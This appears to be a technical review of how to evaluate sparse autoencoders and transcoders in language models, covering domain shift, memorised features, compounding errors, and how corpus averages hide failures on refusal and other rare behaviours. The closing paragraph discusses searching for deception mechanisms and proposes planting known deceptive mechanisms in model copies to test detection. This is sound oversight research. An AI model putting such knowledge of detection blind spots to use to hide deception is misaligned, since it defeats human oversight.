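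Rotation without a refit is not always harmful. Lim and colleagues used it alone on the GPT-2 SAEs with r = 512, and comprehensiveness rose on all three kinds of text. With 512 of 768 dimensions, the method discards much less of the dictionary.

The full method also improved the transcoders on held-out text from the training corpora, raising comprehensiveness from 1.011 to 1.109 in GPT-2 and from 0.746 to 0.820 in Pythia, so some of the improvement is unrelated to the change of text. The gains on new text were larger, at 0.23 to 0.59 in GPT-2 and 0.26 to 0.82 in Pythia, so adapting to the new text probably helped as well. The very low loss of 0.0014 nats is less certain, because it was 0.0121 with twice as many activations and 0.0018 with four times as many. Lim and colleagues ran each method with a single random seed and gave no error bars for the main comparisons.

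They report that their method matches or beats alternatives that need far more data, including SAE Boost and retraining on the new text. But some of these alternatives did suspiciously badly. On the hallucination prompts, a GPT-2 transcoder retrained from scratch on 100 million tokens added 0.2763 nats of loss, nearly six times as much as the unadapted transcoder. A dictionary trained on the target text should normally do better, so the result may reflect a poor training run or too little variety in the prompts.

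The benefit was small on a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. With a Llama Scope SAE, realignment reduced the loss added on the hallucination prompts from 0.0652 to 0.0602 nats, while fine-tuning reduced it to 0.0609. But realignment took about 30 seconds, compared with more than five hours for fine-tuning, so it could be useful to try first for someone with only a little text from a new domain.

Realignment can also change what a feature does, even though it fires on the same text. In one example, GPT-2 had to predict "American". Three features of the original transcoder favoured unrelated words over nationalities by 0.55 logits, but after realignment they favoured nationalities by 1.39. Lim and colleagues picked these features for their effect after realignment, which exaggerates the improvement. In a fairer test, they used the original transcoder to choose features for nationalities, first names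 and professions. The average margin in favour of the right kind of word rose only slightly, for example from 1.31 to 1.39 for nationalities, and 93–96% of the individual effects kept their sign.

### Right outputs from the wrong mechanism

A transcoder can match a layer's outputs very closely and still compute them differently. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic, shows how this can happen. The layer in this toy model takes the absolute value of each input:

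yᵢ = |xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

On random sparse inputs, a transcoder learns the same solution, with one feature for positive values of each input and one for negative values. Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear in 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature for it:

p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

This feature fires on p and outputs p. That output is correct, since the absolute value of p is p, but the original layer has no special mechanism for this input.

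The penalty on active features explains why the transcoder memorises p. The faithful solution needs three features on this input, and the memorised one needs one. If each active feature adds a penalty of c and the input makes up a share q of the data, memorising it lowers the average penalty by about 2cq. This estimate fits Olah's finding that the product of repetition and sparsity pressure determined whether such features appeared.

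The difference appears when the input changes slightly. Suppose λ = 1 and b = 2. The other features can be ignored because they are inactive on p after training. If the first input rises from 1 to 1.1, the original layer's first three outputs are (1.1, 1, 1), but the memorised feature gives (1.1, 1.1, 1.1) because it responds to the three inputs as a single pattern.

Held-out text from the same corpus would not reveal this mistake, because the repeated input is just as common there. Real corpora repeat a lot of text, such as licence notices in code and template tokens in conversations. A transcoder that had memorised a licence notice would score well on code that includes it, but could be inaccurate on an edited version. SAEs can memorise repeated text too, but this is less misleading because an SAE describes only what an activation contains, while researchers read a transcoder's features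 as steps in the model's computation.

Olah suggests training the transcoder to match the layer's Jacobian, the matrix that shows how each output responds to a small change in each input. In the example, the true Jacobian at p has zeros off the diagonal, while the memorised feature links all three inputs to all three outputs. Comparing full Jacobians would be expensive, but it is enough to compare their effects on random vectors v:

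E‖J_MLP v − J_TC v‖²

Adding this term to the training loss removed the memorised feature but left some of the other features slightly rotated. Olah describes the work as very preliminary and does not expect a perfect match in real models. Each neuron in those models takes part in several features, which should blur the true Jacobian.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found signs of a similar problem in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Many features closely match a single neuron, both in what activates them and in what they write. These "neuron features" make up a minority of each dictionary but around half or more of the feature activations in late layers. The transcoders' Jacobians matched the original MLP's mainly on these features, and much less well on the rest.

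Most of the other features also changed between training runs. Of about 32,000 features for one layer of Gemma 3 4B, only 9,800 had a close match in a second run, and 7,600 of these were neuron features. With a million features, only 22,000 matched. We would expect this if many features reflect arbitrary choices made during training, but it doesn't prove that they are wrong, because a layer's computation may have several equally good sparse descriptions. The blurring that Olah describes could lower the Jacobian match even for good features.

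Shabalin and Piotrowski then built a replacement from the model's own neurons. They kept only the most active neurons for each token and trained a linear map to correct the output. In Gemma 3 4B, this replacement explained less variance than transcoders did but changed the model's predictions less, as measured by KL divergence. Some of what transcoders learn therefore improves reconstruction without helping predictions. Transcoders were better at finding specific phrases. The selected transcoder feature fired most strongly on the phrase itself for 76% of the two-word phrases tested, while neurons did so for almost none.

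If this pattern holds on other text, neuron features should be the most reliable part of a transcoder, since the original layer contains the same mechanism. A researcher could test this by comparing Jacobians on, say, Python and Russian, separately for neuron features and other features.

### When further training changes the layers

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, provide a measure of how badly copies of a base model's layers can fit a model that has had further training. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model made from it by further training. Their method keeps the base model's MLPs and trains a small transcoder T at each layer to add the difference:

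MLP_base(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP_reasoning(x)

Each adapter has 8,192 features. The researchers trained them on about 380 million tokens of reasoning written by another model, QwQ-32B, and tested them on 5 million tokens generated by the reasoning model itself. The table shows how often each version's most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's.

| Version | Different top token |
|---|---|
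| Base model | 39.2% |
| Reasoning model with the base model's MLPs | 28.5% |
| The same, with adapters (L0 of 0.1 per layer) | 13.6% |
| The same, with adapters (L0 of 10 per layer) | 9.2% |
| The same, with fine-tuned MLPs instead of adapters | 8.5% |

If transcoders copied every MLP in the base model perfectly, the result would be the hybrid in the second row, which disagrees with the reasoning model on more than a quarter of tokens. On reasoning benchmarks, the hybrid's answers were only slightly longer than the base model's and not much more accurate. Base-model transcoders could therefore score very well on the base model but miss most of the reasoning behaviour. This pair of models is probably a harder case than most pairs of base and chat models, because the further training changed the model's behaviour so much.

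The adapters did much better. With them, the model typically recovered 50–90% of the accuracy that reasoning training adds on three mathematics benchmarks (MATH500, AMC23 and AIME25) and one science benchmark (GPQA Diamond). Its answers were about as long as the reasoning model's, from around 4,000 tokens on MATH500 to 13,000 on AIME25. Some of the remaining gap may come from the training text, since the version with fine-tuned MLPs fell short by a similar amount.

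On these benchmarks, the adapted model also had to continue from its own mistakes. At a disagreement rate of 9%, a 4,000-token answer would contain roughly 370 places where the adapted model predicted a different token. It still often reached the right answer, so most of these differences must have been harmless or recoverable. But the adapters had an easier task than full transcoders, which would have to reproduce each MLP in full.

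Hu and colleagues classified a sample of the adapter features. About 48% resembled ordinary language features, 37% responded to technical content and only 8.6% were directly related to reasoning. Hu and colleagues suggest that reasoning training may have added more knowledge of technical subjects than reasoning-specific structure. The training text could also explain much of the technical share, because reasoning transcripts about mathematics, science and code contain many passages that activate technical features.

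Some of the features also affect the behaviour of the unmodified reasoning model. Hu and colleagues traced words of hesitation, such as "wait", to 2.4% of the adapter features. Removing these from the adapters shortened answers by more than half, with no loss of accuracy on three of the four benchmarks. Suppressing the same features in the unmodified model also shortened its answers and slightly reduced its accuracy. This is good evidence that the adapters captured something the model uses, but only for this one behaviour.

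### How errors compound when every MLP is replaced

Suppose that transcoders replace every MLP, and let δ be the error in the residual stream that one of them, TC, inherits from earlier layers. Leaving attention aside, the error after TC is

δ_next = δ + [TC(x + δ) − TC(x)] + [TC(x) − MLP(x)]

The last bracket is the transcoder's error on a clean input, which single-layer tests measure. The other bracket is the change in the transcoder's output caused by errors from earlier layers. This change depends on the transcoder's Jacobian, so a transcoder with the wrong mechanism can make earlier errors worse even if it is accurate on clean inputs.

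Small differences at each layer can therefore have large effects. Suppose that each of 36 layers adds an error of length 1 in the same direction and multiplies the error it inherits by a constant. The final error is 36 if the constant is 1, 96 if it is 1.05 and 299 if it is 1.10. The numbers are invented and assume the worst case, since errors in different directions would partly cancel out. They show how two kinds of text could look similar in tests of one layer and very different once every layer is replaced. Unfamiliar text may increase both the error each layer adds and the constant by which it multiplies earlier errors.

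Hu and colleagues reduced the problem by training all the adapters together. They included a "bridging" loss, which penalises any change in the final prediction when some layers run with adapters and the rest run as in the reasoning model. Without this loss, mixing adapted and original layers changed the predictions much more, even though the squared error of the hidden activations was still low.

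With the bridging loss, replacing only some layers always changed the predictions less than replacing all of them. This suggests that later adapters don't rely on cancelling the errors of earlier ones. The result comes from reasoning text similar to the adapters' training data, so the adapters might combine less well on other text.

Cross-layer transcoders also learn all layers together, and their fidelity scores often pool different kinds of text. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up 20% to 90% of the text. They trained the cross-layer transcoders on equal amounts of each language to avoid favouring English. They also studied the public model Llama 3.2 1B.

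The transcoders explain more than 70% of the variance and have replacement scores of 0.75 to 0.8. A replacement score is the share of the influence on the model's output that passes through features rather than reconstruction errors. Harrasse and colleagues give these figures only for all five languages together, so one language could score much lower than the others. For example, if four languages scored 0.80 and Arabic scored 0.55, the average would still be 0.75.

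Harrasse and colleagues found features shared across languages in the middle layers and language-specific ones near the output. When their mostly English model failed to give the opposite of "men" in Arabic, its graph of active features lacked a group for men and women that appeared in most of the other languages. Adding the directions of those features produced the correct answer. They conclude that the model doesn't activate this group enough in Arabic. But the transcoder may instead have failed to detect the group, and adding a direction strongly enough can change an answer in either case. Comparing the transcoder's reconstruction errors on the Arabic and English prompts would help distinguish these explanations.

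The transcoders were trained on the same number of tokens in each language, which makes them less likely to fail on Arabic. But Arabic needed 1.97 tokens per word and English 1.53, so the training data held fewer Arabic words than English ones. The training sequences were also only 16 tokens long, or about eight words in Arabic and ten in English. Errors could grow with length, which is worth checking before applying the transcoders to full paragraphs.

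Harrasse and colleagues also fine-tuned the language model on Arabic, German or Chinese and then adapted the transcoder to the fine-tuned model. The feature directions changed most in the last layers. This is consistent with the Dream-7B result, where SAEs from the base model worked well except in layers close to the output.

In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder for a much larger model, Qwen3-8B-Base. Their training data combined ordinary pretraining text, chains of reasoning and instruction-following examples in a ratio of 5:2:1. The transcoder uses 360 features per token across all 36 layers and can divide them unevenly between layers. On held-out text with the same mix, it leaves 27.07% of the variance unexplained, compared with 27.64% for a version that uses ten features in every layer.

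The unexplained share behind that average varies widely between layers. In the version with ten features per layer, it is about 5–12% in the first few layers, more than 40% in layers 15 to 19 and less than 4% in the last layer. The flexible version gives the middle layers more features, but lowers their unexplained share by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. The transcoders could therefore do worse than the overall score suggests on text that depends heavily on the middle layers, as multilingual text may.

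Zhuo and colleagues report the main reconstruction score as a single figure for the whole mixture, five eighths of which is pretraining text. If the transcoder left 22% of the variance unexplained on that text and 35.5% on each of the other two parts, the weighted average would still be about 27%. Gemma Scope 2 likewise evaluates its transcoders mainly on pretraining text. Scoring the Qwen3 transcoder separately on each part would need no new training, because the three parts of the data are already distinct. Running the model with every MLP replaced and measuring KL(p‖q) on each part would show whether errors compound faster on reasoning and instructions than on pretraining text.

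## What a corpus average does and does not imply about one kind of text

The Qwen3 cross-layer transcoder has a single reconstruction score for pretraining text, chains of reasoning and instructions combined. An average like this can set an upper bound on the error for each kind of text, but the bound is only useful for text that makes up a large share of the corpus. Some common scores give no such bound. A behaviour such as refusal may depend on a few tokens, so evidence about it has to come from those tokens and from experiments on the original model.

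### The largest error a rare group can have

Suppose that a group of tokens makes up a share p of the corpus. If D is the average error over all tokens, then

D = p × D_group + (1 − p) × D_rest

If the error can't be negative, D_rest is at least zero, so

D_group ≤ D / p

For example, suppose we measure error as the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without an SAE spliced in, and this error averages 0.05 nats over the corpus.

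| Group's share of the tokens | Largest possible average divergence in the group |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1 nats |
| 10% | 0.5 nats |
| 1% | 5 nats |
| 0.1% | 50 nats |
| None | No limit |

With a divergence of 5 nats, the typical probability of the tokens the original model would write falls to 0.7% of its previous value. A group can reach its limit only if the SAE causes no divergence on all other text. If the divergence on the other 99% of tokens were at least 0.04 nats, a 1% group could average no more than 1.04 nats, which would still cut the typical probability to 35% of its previous value.

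The tokens that decide a behaviour are often rarer than this. In a collection of 200-token chat replies, the first tokens make up 0.5% of the total, so their divergence could average 10 nats and add only 0.05 nats to the overall average. In a corpus of ordinary web pages, their share is practically zero. A language that is rare in the corpus also has little effect on the average. The English-trained SAE for Qwen explained 72% of the variance on English and 35% on Japanese. In a corpus of 99% English and 1% Japanese, the weighted average of these scores would be only about 0.4 percentage points below the English score.

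If a kind of text is missing from the corpus, only a separate test can reveal the error on it. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) describes such tests on simplified language models, rather than on SAEs or transcoders. One simplification, for example, kept only the main directions in the vectors that attention uses to compare tokens. The simplified models behaved like the originals on familiar kinds of data but matched them less well on unfamiliar ones, including programming languages that the models had not seen in training. The original often generalised better than its simplified version suggested. The experiment shows that a good match on one distribution need not extend to another.

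### Why loss added provides no limit

The bound works for squared error and KL divergence because neither can be negative on any token. Loss added can be negative, because a splice may raise the probability of the actual next token. Loss recovered then exceeds 100%, which *C²R* (2026), a paper on SAE training, allows for in its definition of the score.

A small average change in loss can hide a large increase on one kind of text if the loss falls on another. Splicing a base-model SAE into Qwen's chat version lowered the loss on users' messages by 0.51 nats. If such messages made up half of a corpus and replies the other half, the loss on the replies could rise by 0.61 nats and the average increase would still be only 0.05. KL divergence cannot be negative, so an average KL of 0.05 over the same corpus would mean at most 0.1 on the replies.

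Taking absolute values solves part of the problem. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) calculate the absolute difference between the original and spliced loss on each sequence, then average over sequences, so improvements on one sequence cannot cancel damage on another. Improvements on some tokens can still cancel damage on others in the same sequence, because Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal average the loss over each sequence's tokens before taking the difference. The bound therefore applies to groups of sequences but not to groups of tokens, such as the first words of replies.

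Averaging percentage scores can also hide failures on individual prompts, because scores far above 100% on some prompts can offset scores below 0% on others. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) examines circuits, which are small sets of a model's own components that researchers believe perform a particular task. In one task, GPT-2 has to complete text such as "Afterwards, Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a book to" with the right name. The circuit for this task reproduced the model's behaviour on average but not on many individual prompts.

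### A guarantee about the average is still about the average

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal have tried to turn such measurements into a formal guarantee. They collect the features that are active on a calibration sample, then use a separate sample to calculate an upper limit on the original model's average loss. In words, the limit is

average loss with the SAE spliced in, using only the collected features
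+ average absolute difference between the original and spliced losses
+ a penalty for sequences that need other features
+ an allowance for sampling error

They point out that the model's loss can be bounded more tightly without an SAE. They use one to test whether it preserves enough of the model's predictive behaviour for the bound to be informative, which they define as lower than the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens.

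This is a lenient standard. On English web text, uniform guessing gives Llama-3-8B a loss of 17.0 bits per token (a bit is 0.69 nats). With an SAE at layer 20, the certified limit was 12.6 bits, so the SAE passed, but the spliced model's most likely next token matched the original model's only 36% of the time. At layer 30, the limit was 7.9 bits and the tokens matched 67% of the time. These figures may understate the quality of the SAEs, because the researchers applied the same TopK rule to all of them, regardless of the rule each was trained with.

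Two of their examples show how much individual prompts can differ. Both are logical deductions of the same form, and both use the SAE at layer 24. The spliced model correctly completes the one that leads to the conclusion that a violinist is not completely silent on stage, with a divergence of 0.01 from the original. When the conclusion is that an enzyme is not insoluble, the divergence is 1.47 and the spliced model picks the wrong next token. The certificate would be the same for both prompts, though two prompts can't show how common such failures are.

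The guarantee also requires new text to come from the same distribution as the sample, so a certificate for English web pages doesn't cover Russian. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal don't claim that the certificate covers the meaning or causal role of features.

### Pooling can make every group look better

Explained variance can be misleading in another way, because combining several kinds of text changes the variance that the error is compared with. Take two groups of equal size and, for simplicity, activations that are single numbers. One group has a mean of +1 and the other a mean of −1. Within each group the variance is 1 and the SAE's mean squared error is 0.5. Then

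each group alone: explained variance = 1 − 0.5 / 1 = 0.50

both groups pooled: explained variance = 1 − 0.5 / (1 + 1) = 0.75

The extra 1 in the denominator is the variance between the group means. It raises the pooled score above either group's score, even though the SAE is equally accurate in both calculations.

For any number of groups, let p_g be a group's share of the tokens, E_g its mean squared error, V_g its variance and B the variance between the group means. The pooled score is

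1 − Σ p_g E_g / (Σ p_g V_g + B)

If B is zero, this is an average of the groups' scores, weighted by how much variance each group contributes. A positive B raises it above that average, unless the SAE makes no errors.

In the extreme case, an SAE learns only which group a token belongs to and always reconstructs that group's mean. Its explained variance is zero within each group, but on the pooled data it is 0.50 when the group means are +1 and −1, and 0.90 when they are +3 and −3.

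Languages are a realistic example, since there is evidence that a multilingual model shifts its activations by a roughly constant vector for each language. The pooled score of the cross-layer transcoders trained on five languages could therefore be higher than their score within any one language. Researchers could check this by measuring each language's variance around its own mean, the same correction used for a template token.

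The share bound is also weaker for explained variance than for squared error, because a group's score depends on its own variance. Suppose an SAE leaves 25% of the pooled variance unexplained, and a group with 10% of the tokens has a per-token variance half as large as the pooled one. The group's unexplained fraction could be as high as 0.25 / (0.1 × 0.5) = 5, which would make its explained variance −4, far worse than always predicting the group's mean.

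### One direction can hide errors in all the others

Explained variance combines directions as well as tokens, and a few enormous activations can put most of the variance along a single direction, as they do in Qwen-2.5-7B. SAEs reconstruct that direction almost perfectly, so the overall unexplained fraction is roughly the share of variance outside it times the unexplained fraction there. In the experiments of *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, the dominant direction held 96.85% of the variance in GPT-2, and the SAEs left 14.06% of the rest unexplained. The overall figure is therefore

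unexplained overall ≈ 0.0315 × 0.1406 = 0.0044

An explained variance of 99.6% looks close to perfect, even though the SAEs miss about a seventh of everything outside one direction.

This affects comparisons between kinds of text. If the error outside the dominant direction doubled on legal documents, GPT-2's overall score would fall only from 99.6% to 99.1%. The score can also change without any change in reconstruction quality. If an SAE always misses 20% of the variance outside the dominant direction, the unexplained share of the total variance is 0.6% on a text where that direction holds 97% of the variance, and 6% on a text where it holds 70%.

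The hidden error affects the model's predictions. In one experiment, the researchers removed the dominant direction before training the SAE, then added it back unchanged to the reconstruction. In Qwen-2.5-7B, this reduced the loss added by the reconstruction from 0.115 to 0.065 nats, while overall explained variance rose by only about 0.01 percentage points. Two thirds of the improvement in reconstruction outside the dominant direction came from the 2% of tokens with the longest activation vectors. On those tokens, an ordinary SAE used about 63 of its 64 active features to rebuild the dominant direction.

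A search for the features behind a behaviour can go wrong for the same reason. Researchers often rank features by how much the loss rises when they remove each one. In Pythia-1.4B, most of the top 50 features helped to rebuild the dominant direction. The researchers edited the activations of five of them to make the model switch between "is" and "are" when the subject of a sentence changed, but this never worked. When they excluded features aligned with the dominant direction from the ranking, the edits worked in 32% of cases, and they did not have to retrain the SAE.

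How much of this applies to a published SAE depends on how its developers prepared the activations. For the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope SAEs tested, the unexplained share was only 2–5% higher outside the dominant direction than overall. For Gemma Scope 2 it was about twice as high, and for Qwen-Scope nearly 100 times as high. Qwen-Scope's difference almost disappeared when the researchers left out activations with extremely large norms, as its developers had done in training. Leaving out the first token of each text cuts the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but the share stays at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

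### Equal error, different information

Even a reliable measure of error doesn't show what information an SAE has lost. In *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, Deshpande (2026) proves that two reconstructions can have the same squared error and L0 but preserve different information. Deshpande measures information with a readout, a linear regression that predicts some property of the text from the activation, with a penalty on large weights. He fits one readout to the original activations and another to the reconstructions, and compares their predictions.

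The proof needs only two tokens and two directions. In the following version, one direction marks harmful requests and the other marks French text. One token is harmful and the other is French, so the original activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Two SAEs, A and B, each use one feature per token:

A: (1.5, 0) and (0, 1)

B: (1, 0) and (0, 1.5)

Both have a total squared error of 0.5² = 0.25. With a penalty of 0.5, a readout for either property gives t² / (t² + 1) on the token that has the property, where t is the length of that token's activation. This is 0.5 for the original activations, where t = 1, and 2.25 / 3.25 = 0.69 when t = 1.5.

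| Readout | Original | SAE A | SAE B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| French | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Suppose two SAEs have the same squared error, the same L0 and the same average distortion over all possible readouts. SAE A distorts the readout for harm and preserves the one for French, while SAE B does the reverse. Someone who studies refusal should prefer SAE B, but couldn't tell that from these scores.

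The proof shows that such pairs exist, but not how often trained SAEs differ in this way. It also concerns readouts newly fitted to the reconstructions, whereas a language model's later layers have fixed weights. Deshpande therefore ran a separate experiment on GPT-2 Small, training three pairs of SAEs. One SAE in each pair had an extra training objective that rewarded preserving readouts. The squared errors within a pair differed by at most about 0.3%.

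On web text, the SAEs with the extra objective changed the model's predictions slightly less; their KL divergence was 1.0–2.6% lower. But in all three pairs, these SAEs made the model less accurate at completing a sentence with the right name, by 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points on 2,048 prompts. The differences are small and come from one layer of a small model, but they show that an SAE with a better corpus average can do worse on a specific task in practice.

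The refusal results for Gemma 2 2B fit this pattern. The base-model and fine-tuned SAEs increased loss on web text by roughly the same amount, but they differed in how well they preserved the refusal direction.

### Where an average is enough

Averages are still useful for choosing between dictionaries. When two SAEs process the same text, differences in predictability between texts don't affect the comparison. A poor average is also more conclusive than a good one, because the error on some part of the corpus must be at least as large as the average. The test suite paper *SAEBench* (2025) treats a good balance of sparsity and fidelity as necessary but not sufficient, and cautions that small gains may not improve representations or results in applications. An average is also more precise than a score for a small group, and researchers can compute it without deciding beforehand which kinds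 of text matter.

An imperfect replacement model can be good enough for exploratory work if researchers later test the findings on the original model. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, discuss an example in which Anthropic researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A graph built with a cross-layer transcoder suggested that the model first represented Texas and then answered "Austin". This was only a hypothesis, because the graph described the replacement model. The researchers then suppressed the Texas feature in the original model and added one for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento".

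This change would probably not have occurred if the transcoder had misrepresented the computation, so the check is partly independent of the transcoder's average fidelity. Šekrst and Geld point out that it isn't fully independent, since the edited features still come from the transcoder. The check also takes a lot of work for each prompt.

He and colleagues measured the fidelity of their Qwen3 suite only on the kind of educational web pages it was trained on. The scores are a reasonable basis for comparing dictionary sizes or layers, but such pages contain so few refusals to harmful requests that the scores set no useful limit on the error for refusals. For their case study on refusal, they instead looked for features that were active while the assistant refused to explain how to hack into a computer, then showed that strengthening selected features could make the models refuse. This intervention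 supports the claim that those features can cause refusals, and would do so even if the fidelity scores were mediocre.

### What a claim about one behaviour needs

Researchers should first test the SAE on text where the behaviour occurs. For refusal, that text is harmful and harmless requests in the chat template, with the model's own replies. They should report both the clean loss on this text and the loss the SAE adds, so that readers can judge the size of the change, along with the KL divergence at the tokens that determine whether the model refuses. They should also generate replies from the model with the SAE spliced in and count how often it still refuses. If the original model refuses 95% of harmful requests and the spliced model refuses 60%, the SAE has lost something important, even if its corpus average is good.

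The average over these prompts can hide failures too, so the evaluation should include the worst cases. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for the worst cases of three circuits. They replaced the outputs of all components outside a circuit with outputs from another input, and measured how far the predictions moved from those of the full model. For the circuit that completes sentences with names, the divergence averaged 5.2 across a million pairs of inputs, but it exceeded 9.2 in the worst 1% and reached 14.6. Many of the worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace. They suspect that components outside the circuit become important when the object in the sentence is romantic.

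The worst cases can also be reassuring. Another circuit completes phrases about a period of years, where the second year has to be later than the first. Even in its ten worst cases, the circuit's most likely answer was the same as the full model's.

A test like this doesn't need an enormous sample. With 1,049 independently chosen prompts, the sixth-largest divergence is at least as high as the true 99th percentile with 95% probability. A similar guarantee for the 99.9th percentile, with 99.9% probability, takes about 31,000 prompts. Both guarantees apply only to prompts from the sampled distribution, so neither covers a new kind of jailbreak.

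Scores for small groups are noisy, and the worst of many groups will look bad partly by chance. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) therefore estimates how much a circuit's score on 200 prompts varies from resampling alone before treating a difference between groups as real. Scores on individual prompts need even more caution. According to *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), they can rise and fall erratically as researchers add components to a circuit, so an extreme score doesn't always mean a dramatic difference in behaviour. It is sensible to define the groups in advance where possible, and to use new prompts to retest any that look unusually bad.

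The last piece of evidence is an intervention on the original model. Showing that a feature can influence refusal only requires changing the feature and comparing the effect with that of changing random features. Claiming that a set of features accounts for refusal requires the stricter tests described earlier, which set the features to zero and check whether the reconstruction error carries part of the signal.

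A claim of absence is the hardest to support. If researchers search an SAE or transcoder for a mechanism of deception and find none, they have no feature to intervene on. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, concludes that such a search shows only that the researchers did not find the mechanism in the SAE or transcoder, which is far from a useful safety guarantee. The mechanism could lie in the part of the activation that the SAE or transcoder fails to reconstruct. Researchers could test how informative a negative result is by training copies of the model to deceive in known ways, applying the same SAE or transcoder and search method to them, and counting how many of the planted mechanisms they find.
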